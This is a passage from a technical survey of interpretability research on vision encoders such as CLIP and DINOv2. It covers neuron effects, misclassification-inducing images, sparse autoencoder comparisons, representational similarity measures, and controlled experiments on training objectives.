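The methods so far describe what activates a neuron. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) examines how a neuron affects the embedding. It uses a different CLIP model, the vision transformer ViT-B/32, in which a neuron is a unit in the small network at the end of each layer.

Such a neuron's direct effect on the output, which reaches the embedding without passing through any later layer, is negligible. Researchers usually measure its indirect effect, through everything downstream, by replacing its activation with its average and seeing what changes. This can hide the neuron's role because other parts of the network compensate for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues instead isolated the second-order effect, which passes from the neuron through the later attention heads to the output. Removing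 the indirect effects of all the neurons in layer 9 left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%. Removing only their second-order effects lowered it to 29.6%, because the rest of the network could not compensate.

Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. To a good approximation, that effect always points the same way:

*φ*(*I*) ≈ *x*(*I*) *r* + *b*,

where *φ*(*I*) is what the neuron adds to the embedding of image *I*, *r* is a fixed direction, *b* is a constant vector, and *x*(*I*) is a number that depends on the image. Captions share this space, so the researchers could write *r* as a weighted sum of the embeddings of a few words or phrases. One neuron's list included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet". Whenever a yacht activates this neuron, the neuron also moves the embedding a little towards open-topped cars.

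This suggests a way to predict mistakes. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, the researchers took *v*, the difference between the embeddings of the two class captions, and selected the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions lay most closely along it. They then scored every word *j* in a list of 30,000:

score(*j*) = Σₙ *γ*ₙⱼ (*v* · *r*ₙ),

where *γ*ₙⱼ is the weight of word *j* in the description of neuron *n*. High-scoring words name things that should shift CLIP's choice between the two classes, even if they have nothing obvious to do with either. A language model wrote scene descriptions that combined a dog with some of the top 25 words but avoided deer, and an image generator turned them into pictures. The researchers removed by hand any picture that contained a deer or lacked a dog.

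On average, 22.7 of 100 pictures fooled CLIP when it had to choose between "dog" and "deer". Using words from 100 random neurons instead fooled it 0.3 times, and using words chosen for their similarity to *v*, without any neurons, fooled it 3.3 times. The rates for the other four pairs of classes were much lower, between 5.3 and 8.0. For birds mistaken for frogs, the advantage over similar words (8.0 against 5.0) was within the variation between runs. For ships mistaken for trucks, the method fooled CLIP 5.7 times and the alternatives never did. A neuron's mixed meanings therefore predict errors, but usually only a few per hundred pictures.

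These pictures work without any text in them, so a defence against typographic attacks would not necessarily stop them. The weakness may not come from caption training, because neurons in other networks can have mixed meanings too. But the method uses CLIP's text encoder to describe each neuron's direction in words, so it cannot be run unchanged on a model without one, such as DINOv2. This makes it hard to say whether such models share the weakness.

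### Whether neurons are the right unit

Researchers have disagreed for over a decade about whether single neurons are easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a 2013 study of vision models that found no difference. Goh and colleagues, who studied CLIP, had the impression that its single neurons were easier to interpret.

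By 2023, scepticism about interpreting single neurons was standard. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. It gave the example of a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. The mix of concepts sharing a neuron would then be more or less arbitrary, and researchers would first have to separate them. They usually did this with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations as a few active features.

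In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata had worked on the 2021 CLIP paper, which cited the cat-and-car neuron as a case of two unrelated meanings. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars.

Cammarata proposes more broadly that neurons grow by generalising from what they already detect. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. The 2021 paper had reported something similar in CLIP, where one neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

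Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in a version of Inception v1 retrained with ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data. Almost none were in the original. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. The exact figure depends on the minimum activation counted and on what qualifies as a single function.

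Other work on language models supports parts of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions in terms of neurons can be as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even readable neurons rarely act alone.

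In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model. Its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They tested one model, and inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the loss within the same limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Researchers would therefore have more neurons to interpret for each word in larger models, even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

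Others doubt the larger claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one concept. Yachts, motorhomes and cabriolets look like unrelated meanings in Gandelsman and colleagues' list, but someone who agrees with Cammarata could call them all vehicles for leisure. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker. The finance neuron has a coherent meaning, which is why "$$$" works as evidence of a piggy bank. Neurons with a single coherent meaning might make typographic attacks easier to explain, but no less common.

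Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a transformer's neurons need little superposition, but that the vectors passing between layers do contain it. The class token is one of those vectors. If Linsefors is right, an encoder could have clear neurons and still have an embedding in which many concepts overlap, which would make the San Francisco case unsurprising.

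The numbers from late 2026 come mostly from language models, and the retrained Inception v1 was trained on labels. For CLIP's vision transformer, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that 10% to 15% of neurons and autoencoder features could steer the model's output, and that the autoencoders had thousands more of these steerable features than the neurons did. Sparse autoencoders therefore remain a reasonable tool for comparing vision models, whatever the outcome in language models.

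### What one model cannot show about its objective

Goh and colleagues regarded multimodal neurons as a natural result of aligning images with text, and wrote that typographic attacks work only on models with such neurons. Both ideas are plausible, but studying CLIP alone cannot establish either. CLIP and Inception v1 differ in many ways besides their training objective, and Cammarata's retraining shows how much architecture alone can change what researchers see in a network's neurons. Goh and colleagues also acknowledged that earlier models might contain multimodal neurons that nobody had found.

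One comparison in the 2021 paper does change the objective. CLIP's developers gave the researchers a model from their earlier experiments, trained to predict captions word by word instead of matching them to images. Its features seemed "pretty similar" to CLIP's. This is an informal impression without measurements, but it suggests that the matching loss is not essential and that learning from captions in some form may be enough. The strong word–object alignment in DINOv3-H is evidence that captions are not necessary either.

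Which concepts get their own neuron also depends partly on chance. Every CLIP model in the study had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom, which a Europe neuron seemed to cover instead. These models all learned from captions, so the training objective does not explain the difference. Attributing a neuron's absence from a self-supervised model to its objective would therefore require several training runs of each kind of model.

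## Comparing the concepts inside ready-made models

Goh and colleagues could not tell whether captions caused CLIP's multimodal neurons. Later researchers directly compared CLIP-style models, self-supervised models and supervised classifiers. Most used ready-made models, so they could show that two models have different concept inventories (the things and properties for which each has an identifiable internal feature), but not that the training objective caused the difference.

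Even listing the differences is hard, because nothing links the neurons of one network to those of another. Neuron 244 responds to Spider-Man in one CLIP model, but there is no reason for neuron 244 in DINOv2 to respond to anything similar. Researchers need a way to list each model's features and match them across models.

### Splitting an activation into features

The usual tool for listing features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers train it on the activations of a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. Let *x* be the vector for one image patch at some layer. The autoencoder computes

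*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

and then rebuilds the original vector as

*x̂* = *D* *f* + *b*.

The matrices *E* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *c* are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector *f* is much longer than *x*, and each of its entries is one feature. The *k*th column of *D*, written *d*ₖ, is the direction that feature *k* contributes to the rebuilt vector, and *f*ₖ is the size of the contribution. Training minimises

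*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σₖ *f*ₖ.

The squared error penalizes reconstruction errors, and the sum penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder tends to describe each patch with only a few features. The number *λ* sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity and has no single correct value. Researchers then name each feature after the images that activate it most, for example "blue feathers".

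A name chosen this way is a guess about what the feature does. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, tested such guesses by suppressing features. They first record the rebuilding error, *e* = *x* − *x̂*. They then lower the chosen feature, rebuild the vector and add *e* back. If they set the feature to zero, everything else cancels and the edited vector is

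*x*′ = *x* − *f*ₖ *d*ₖ.

The edit removes one direction from the activation and leaves the rest alone, including whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. If that uncaptured part were lost, a prediction might change just because the autoencoder's reconstruction was inaccurate. The rest of the system then processes the edited activation, *x*′, and the researchers check whether the output changes as they would expect from the feature's name.

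In one test, a classifier built on CLIP labelled a photograph as a blue jay. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed the "blue feathers" feature, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another test, they suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2 across a beach scene. The system relabelled the sandy patches as earth or water and left other regions almost unchanged. These results are good evidence that the features affect the output, but they are presented as individual examples, without a success rate across many features.

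### Brazil, accidents and lamps

Stevens and colleagues used the same tool to compare CLIP with DINOv2. They trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on patch vectors from layer 11 of 12. Both models were Base-sized vision transformers. The CLIP model (ViT-B/16) used 16-pixel patches, while the paper gives DINOv2's patch size as 16 pixels in one place and 14 in another. Each vector has 768 numbers, so each autoencoder had 32 features per number.

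One CLIP feature activates on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another activates on the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not on the Belgian flag. The researchers searched DINOv2's autoencoder for a counterpart to the Brazil feature and found a feature that activated on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps.

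The researchers found a similar result for accidents. One CLIP feature activated on photographs of car and plane crashes, cartoons of crashes, and damaged metal in general. The nearest DINOv2 feature did not activate reliably on the same pictures. DINOv2 had features for visual details such as crumpled metal, but the researchers found none that covered accidents in both photographs and cartoons. They concluded that training with captions teaches a model to group things that look different but mean the same, and that purely visual training does not.

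The evidence about CLIP is fairly convincing, partly because it matches the region neurons that Goh and colleagues found in a different CLIP model. The evidence about DINOv2 is much weaker. The researchers found their examples by hand and inferred that a concept was absent when a search found no matching feature. They also chose *λ* and the learning rate by looking at the resulting features. Their suppression tests covered features such as feathers and sand, but not Brazil or accidents.

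A difference in training images could also produce this result. Curated collections guided the choice of DINOv2's images. If those collections contain few crashes or Brazilian street scenes, DINOv2 had less opportunity to learn about them, whatever its training objective.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) found more abstraction in DINOv2. The researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges ImageNet's categories in a hierarchy, so that corgis come under dogs. For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet group containing every category that activates it. The feature's coverage is the share of that group's ImageNet categories that activate it. A feature that activates on killer whales and grey whales, ImageNet's two kinds of whale, has a coverage of 1.

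Across 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the model's own 61,440 units. One late layer had 90 features that each covered a whole group of several categories, such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments or warships. Such features are a tiny share of the total, and members of these groups often look alike. Still, an image-only model can form categories broader than a single kind of object.

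Olson and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs and tested them on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same kinds of objects. The classifier on DINOv2's embeddings reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for CLIP and 27.3% for a ResNet trained on ImageNet labels. On sketches, the figures were 62.2%, 53.5% and 28.8%. The models differ in size and architecture as well as objective, so we can't use these results to rank the objectives. But they are evidence that DINOv2's representations aren't tied to one visual style, at least for objects.

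Another difference is that Stevens and colleagues used patch vectors, while Olson and colleagues used the class token. An accident is a property of a whole scene, so a feature for accidents could be easier to find in the class token.

### Features that models share

Looking in one model for another's most striking features is likely to exaggerate the differences between them. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) instead looked for what models have in common. They compared individual neurons in eight models, three that generate images and five that analyse them (a supervised ResNet-50, two DINO models, a masked autoencoder and a convolutional CLIP).

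A generator produced 1,600 pictures, and the researchers recorded where in each picture every neuron was active. They calculated the correlation between neurons in different models over all pictures and positions, and kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five best matches. They matched each of the five image-analysing models to the generator this way, and counted a concept as shared if the same generator neuron had a partner in all five. After merging near-duplicates, they typically had about 50 shared concepts for each dataset.

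For pictures of tench, which often show an angler holding the fish, the shared concepts included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish itself, contours and shading. Dravid and colleagues don't say what proportion of each model's neurons had a match. Their method would miss any concept that the generator lacks, and correlation can mislead. One pair of neurons that seemed to detect a dog's tongue was also active where the tongue would have been in a picture of a dog with its mouth closed.

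Four of the five image-analysing models had trained on ImageNet, one with labels and three without. The shared concepts therefore show that different objectives can lead to the same features when the training images are the same. They don't show that the features would also appear with different training images, although CLIP, which trained on web pictures, had them too. The original method failed on diffusion models, the most common type of image generator today, but *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports matches between diffusion transformers and CLIP-style models at four sizes.

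Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, measured more closely how much models share concepts, using one model from each family of objectives: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. They gave each model its own encoder and decoder but a common list of 6,144 features. At each training step they encoded an image's activations from one randomly chosen model, then used the resulting features to rebuild the activations of all three. Each feature therefore has the same position in the list for every model, so features don't have to be matched between models afterwards.

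To see how evenly the models use a feature, they calculated its firing entropy,

*H*ₖ = −(1/log 3) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's activations that come from model *i*. The value is 1 if all three models activate the feature equally often and 0 if only one ever does. If two models use it equally and the third never does, *H*ₖ is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. Over 1,000 features, about a sixth of the total, were at the peak near 1. A second cluster lay around 0.6, and few features were below 0.2.

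The models could use a feature equally but activate it on different images, so the researchers also counted how often all three activated it on the same patch. The table's last column shows how many joint features have a counterpart (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in an SAE trained on that model alone.

| Model | Objective | Activations shared by all three models | Joint features also found by a separate SAE |
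|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | image-only self-supervision | 26.6% | 26% |
| SigLIP | caption matching | 34.4% | 23% |
| Vision transformer | label prediction | 32.6% | 38% |

For the hundred or so features that contribute most to rebuilding the activations, the overlap was 50% to 80%. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Part of that link is automatic, because they measure a feature's importance by its average activation, and a feature that is active more often has both a higher average and more chances to coincide across models. Training a single list of features for three models also favours features that all three can use. The figures are therefore a rough guide to how much the models have in common, and a different autoencoder could give different ones.

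The features used mainly by one model tell us more about the effect of the training objective. Those specific to DINOv2 respond to perspective and shape, including lines that converge towards a vanishing point, tilted views, and the top faces of boxes. One SigLIP feature responds to star shapes and to the printed word "star", sometimes to only some of its letters. Another responds to musical instruments and written notes.

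The star feature resembles CLIP's multimodal neurons and is what caption matching should produce. But the paper illustrates such features with only a few examples and doesn't count them. The comparison also left out DINOv3-H, which has strong word–object alignment without training on captions, so the absence of such a feature in DINOv2 doesn't show that image-only models in general lack it.

### Comparing whole embeddings

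Some researchers avoid the problem of identifying features by comparing entire embeddings. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* and *Y* hold two models' embeddings of the same images, one image per row, with the average embedding subtracted. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the embeddings are identical apart from a rotation and a change of scale. It is high when pairs of images that are similar for one model are similar for the other as well.

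Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, calculated CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on 23 datasets. Caption-trained models were the most similar to each other, regardless of architecture. The researchers also asked whether two models that are relatively similar on one dataset, such as flowers, remain so on another, such as medical images. For each pair of datasets, they correlated the two sets of similarity scores, and the average correlation was 0.756. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between caption-trained models and supervised classifiers. Architecture made little difference, and model size mattered less than the objective.

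This is some of the broadest evidence that the objective matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. None of the caption-trained models had trained on ImageNet, only caption-trained models had used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k was a supervised classifier. The researchers acknowledge this overlap and also note that they took embeddings from different points in the networks for different objectives, which may explain some of the greater consistency of self-supervised models.

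Other researchers argue that the objective matters less as models improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the hypothesis that capable models converge on the same representation of the world, whatever their objective or type of data. Part of their evidence was that vision and language models became more similar as they grew larger and more capable. If the hypothesis is right, differences such as the missing Brazil feature should fade with scale.

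*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of that growth came from how researchers measured it. CKA gives unrelated embeddings a positive score, and the score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of images. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. This favours deep models because they have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

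Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which text belonged to which image and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. If *s* is the original score and *τ* is a level that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

max(0, (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)).

The correction lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.17 if *τ* is 0.4. The researchers applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and their texts. The vision models included supervised classifiers, masked autoencoders, DINOv2 and CLIP. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure, which counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours two models share, kept its correlation of about 0.85. Chance overlap on that measure is only about 1% here (10 divided by 1,023), regardless of the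 models' width.

They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart those items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also used 204 model pairs and found that the agreement weakens as the required match in cosine similarity gets closer.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical, even about whether models agree on nearest neighbours. When they used more images but still compared a fixed number of neighbours, agreement between vision and language models fell. This would happen if the models agree on broad categories but not on details, because in a large collection an image's nearest neighbours all belong to the same category. Agreement between vision and language models was close to that between two models of the same type for categories, but lower for the order of items within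 a category. Better language models had tended to agree more with vision models, but this trend levelled off in recent ones.

Some evidence suggests that the training objective affects convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by predicting the embedding of one view of the data from another. It proves that models trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds of data depict the same world and the matched views in each are related in the same way. In its experiments, a text encoder with 109 million parameters agreed with vision models more closely than language models trained to predict the next word did, even though those models were 660 times larger.

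Most of this debate concerns vision and language models, so it gives only indirect evidence about two vision models with different objectives. It also gives little evidence about attacks. Scores averaged over a thousand ordinary pictures could be nearly the same for two encoders even if they represent an apple with an "iPod" note on it very differently.

### How far to trust a missing feature

Claims about which concepts a model lacks depend on how well an SAE captures the model, and recent studies give reasons for caution. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. To score each feature, they used one model to describe image patches in words and a language model to guess from five images what the feature detects. The language model then used its guess to predict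 the feature's activations on ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The table gives the average scores on a set of 100 ImageNet categories.

| Type of SAE | DINOv2 | Supervised transformer | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| TopK (keeps only the largest features) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit (picks features one at a time) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

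The ranking of the encoders depends on the type of autoencoder. SigLIP's features are the easiest to interpret with the standard type and the hardest with matching pursuit. Someone who tried only one type could draw the wrong conclusion about which objective produces clearer concepts. All nine SAEs in the table explained at least 89% of the variance in the activations, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee interpretable features. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that their score did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of SAE quality.

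These results may be too pessimistic. About half of the features in the standard SAEs were active at a time, which is hardly sparse. A low score can also result from either an unclear feature or a poor description of a patch. Human and automatic scores correlated at 0.62 in a survey of 16 people, but the survey covered only two features and 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87.

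Other studies suggest that some features never activate and others respond to too wide a range of images. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) tested two publicly available SAEs for CLIP and found that only 41% to 55% of the features were ever active on large sets of images. On ImageNet, images that activated the same feature had average similarities of 0.519 and 0.521 for the two SAEs, barely above the 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. Building sparsity into CLIP's own training raised the share of active features to over 85% and the similarity to as much as 0.559.

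*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) reports that SAE features in a vision-language model had less consistent meanings for images than for text. One layer scored 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text, where higher is better. A feature for a park bench, for example, might also be active on the surrounding grass.

SAE features may also be hard to reproduce. Chiaburu and colleagues cite five papers that describe them as fragile or unstable. In vision, Thasarathan and colleagues found that only 23% to 38% of the features in their joint SAE had a counterpart in an SAE trained on one of the same models alone. They regard the rest as concepts that joint training reveals, but the result also means that changing the training procedure changes most of the features found, even though the vision encoder stays the same. Stevens and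 colleagues compared one SAE for CLIP with one for DINOv2, so some of the differences they saw could come from the SAEs rather than the vision models.

These problems affect claims that a concept is missing much more than claims that it is present. If a feature activates on many kinds of Brazilian scenes but not on similar scenes from elsewhere, the encoder must distinguish them, even if the SAE is unstable. But an SAE can fail to show a concept that the encoder represents. The concept may be split among several features, as San Francisco seemed to be spread over many neurons in CLIP. It may lie in another layer, or in the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. It may also be too rare in the SAE's training images. Stevens and colleagues trained theirs on images from ImageNet, which is organised mostly around objects and animals.

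A linear probe would be a more direct test of whether DINOv2 has a concept of accidents. Researchers could train it on photographs of crashes and of intact vehicles, then test it on cartoons of both. If the probe succeeded, it would show that DINOv2's embeddings encode the concept across styles even though no single SAE feature represents it. If it failed on DINOv2 but worked on CLIP, the evidence for a real difference between the models would be much stronger, though differences in their training images could still be the cause.

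## Training on the same images with different objectives

To rule out differences in training images, researchers have to train models from scratch with the same architecture and images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) argue in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that any difference between two such models must come from the loss.

### What remains unequal

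Some differences besides the objective remain. A caption-trained model also gets the captions, so these experiments measure the combined effect of the captions and the objective. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, tried to make CLIP and SimCLR as alike as possible and listed the differences they could not remove. For example, CLIP needs a second network for text and compares each image with half as many non-matching examples as SimCLR does.

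How training alters each image also matters. When Santurkar and colleagues used only CLIP's usual resizing and cropping, CLIP's average accuracy on new tasks fell by 10% and SimCLR's by 50%. If they had compared the methods with each one's usual alterations, they would have wrongly attributed part of that difference to the captions.

Researchers must also choose whether to equalise the number of images or the amount of computation. The two differ because DINOv2-style training processes ten crops of every image, while CLIP processes one. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same computation and the same pool of images. A linear probe on ImageNet then reached 73.0% with the CLIP-style encoder and 61.5% with the image-only one. Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of images and found almost no difference on the same test. The studies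 differ in other ways too, but whether two objectives appear equally good at recognising objects depends partly on which quantity the researchers held equal.

### Labels against captions in 2022

The early controlled studies included label prediction, which the two main studies from 2025 left out. Fang and colleagues wanted to know why CLIP lost so little accuracy on unusual test images. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, but OpenAI's CLIP models lost only 6. Many people credited the captions CLIP was trained on.

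To test this, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. These images now had both a label and a caption, so the same network could learn from either. They measured what they call effective robustness,

*ρ* = *A*₂ − *β*(*A*₁),

where *A*₁ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, *A*₂ is its accuracy on the unusual images, and *β* gives the *A*₂ that an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same *A*₁ would reach. This removes the advantage that a model gets just from being more accurate overall.

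On most of the unusual test sets, which included sketches, artworks and objects in odd positions, the caption-trained models followed the same trend as the classifiers. Neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came from its more diverse training images, and that captions helped only indirectly, by making it possible to use such images without labelling them. The results show that people can easily mistake an effect of the data for an effect of the objective. But the tests cover natural changes in images, not attacks, so they don't settle whether captions make typographic attacks work.

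The same experiments suggest that the wording of the captions matters more than the loss function. CLIP reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet when trained with the Flickr text, and 50.5% when every caption was "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The ordinary classifier reached 48.7%.

Santurkar and colleagues added an image-only method, SimCLR, to the comparison. They trained SimCLR, CLIP and a supervised classifier on about 120,000 photographs from COCO, which has both object labels and carefully written captions. The classifier predicted COCO's own labels best (90.6%, against 89.0% for SimCLR and 88.4% for CLIP). But on 12 other datasets, linear probes averaged 47.2% for the classifier, 56.0% for SimCLR and 57.5% for CLIP. One would expect this if label prediction discards information that the labels don't require, although 120,000 images is a small training set.

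Whether captions helped depended on the amount of data. With 100,000 images and their titles from Flickr, CLIP scored 34.7% and SimCLR 55.5%. With 500,000, CLIP rose to 58.8% while SimCLR barely changed, at 55.4%. CLIP needed so many images partly because Flickr titles often don't describe the picture.

Since then, label prediction has moved much closer to caption matching. In *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier, SuperClass, to predict the words and word fragments in each image's caption. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, with more weight on rare words. If the captions of book covers include the titles, telling the titles apart lowers SuperClass's loss, because each title supplies different labels. It would not help a classifier trained to label every cover "book jacket".

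Huang and colleagues trained SuperClass and CLIP on the same collection of about 1.3 billion images, showing each model 13 billion examples. After they added a text encoder to SuperClass, its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 79.7%, against 79.0% for CLIP. When connected to a language model, SuperClass also did clearly better than CLIP on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. *SuperCLIP* (2025) adds a similar word-prediction loss to CLIP's own and reports improvements in classification and retrieval. The 2022 results for classifiers with fixed categories therefore don't apply to label prediction in general. The content of the labels seems to matter more than whether the model predicts or matches them.

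### Ten million images

Liu and colleagues compared CLIP with the original DINO. Both encoders were Base-sized vision transformers with 16-pixel patches, trained for 20 passes over the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of web images and captions. The table shows linear-probe accuracy.

| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 90.7% | 92.1% |
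| Stanford Cars (makes and models) | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flowers (flower species) | 78.7% | 80.7% |

The official versions of the two models, which differ in both training data and objective, scored 79.5% and 76.1% on ImageNet. That lead disappeared when both models were trained on the same images, so it probably came from the data. On Stanford Cars, the official CLIP led by 19.6 points and the CLIP trained on the same images as the other model led by 20.6, so the objective, including its captions, is a much better explanation for that gap.

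Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help a model distinguish similar categories. Their results on cars and birds support this, but their results on flowers don't. One possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that people who post pictures of cars often name the car model, while people who post pictures of flowers less often name the species.

The researchers then searched the training images for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to show the same type of object or contain the same text, even in different styles. Those similar only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style, or to differ in orientation.

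The published pairs are a selection, but Liu and colleagues also ran two small numerical checks. For images that each showed a different letter or digit, the average similarity was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP separated the characters more. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, the average was 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP, so CLIP doesn't spread all images further apart than DINO does. They take the pattern result as evidence that DINO is more sensitive to visual patterns, but a difference of 0.019 is too small to be strong evidence.

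To test the encoders in a larger system, the researchers connected each to Vicuna-7B, a language model, using the LLaVA-1.5 design for vision-language models. They trained both systems identically and gave them multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. Accuracy was about the same on general questions (46.2% for both), reasoning (41.2% with CLIP and 41.5% with DINO), and documents and charts (33.2% and 33.1%). But on the two datasets about reading text in images, accuracy was 47.5% with CLIP and 40.0% with DINO.

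The size of that gap depends on the language model. With Qwen2-7B in place of Vicuna, the scores on the reading questions were 51.4% and 47.6%, which is half the earlier difference. A gap of nearly 4 points also appeared on general questions, where there had been none. These scores therefore reflect both what an encoder represents and how well a particular language model can use it.

Two changes to the caption training did not improve results. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's yes-or-no version lowered the average over all 20 datasets from 41.4% to 40.8%, and using a frozen Vicuna-7B as the text encoder lowered it to 40.5%. The first result fits the calculation with the four book covers, where both formulas rewarded reading about equally. But an average over 20 datasets could hide a change in reading ability, and 10 million captions may be too few for a stronger text encoder to help.

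### Two billion images

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on a far larger scale in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained CLIP models, DINOv2-style models (Web-DINO) and masked autoencoders (Web-MAE) on the same 2 billion web images. The CLIP and Web-DINO models had 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the Web-MAE models had 1 to 5 billion.

To test an encoder, they froze it and trained a small network, called an adapter, to convert its output into input for the language model Llama-3 8B. They then trained the adapter and the language model together on questions about images. They tested on 16 sets of questions, four of which involve text or charts. The table gives the average accuracy on those four, calculated from the published scores.

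| Parameters in the encoder | CLIP | Web-DINO | Web-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36.5% | 23.3% | 26.5% |
| 2 billion | 36.1% | 26.8% | 30.2% |
| 3 billion | 36.8% | 28.3% | 31.1% |
| 5 billion | 34.9% | 30.2% | 32.7% |
| 7 billion | 35.3% | 31.4% | not trained |

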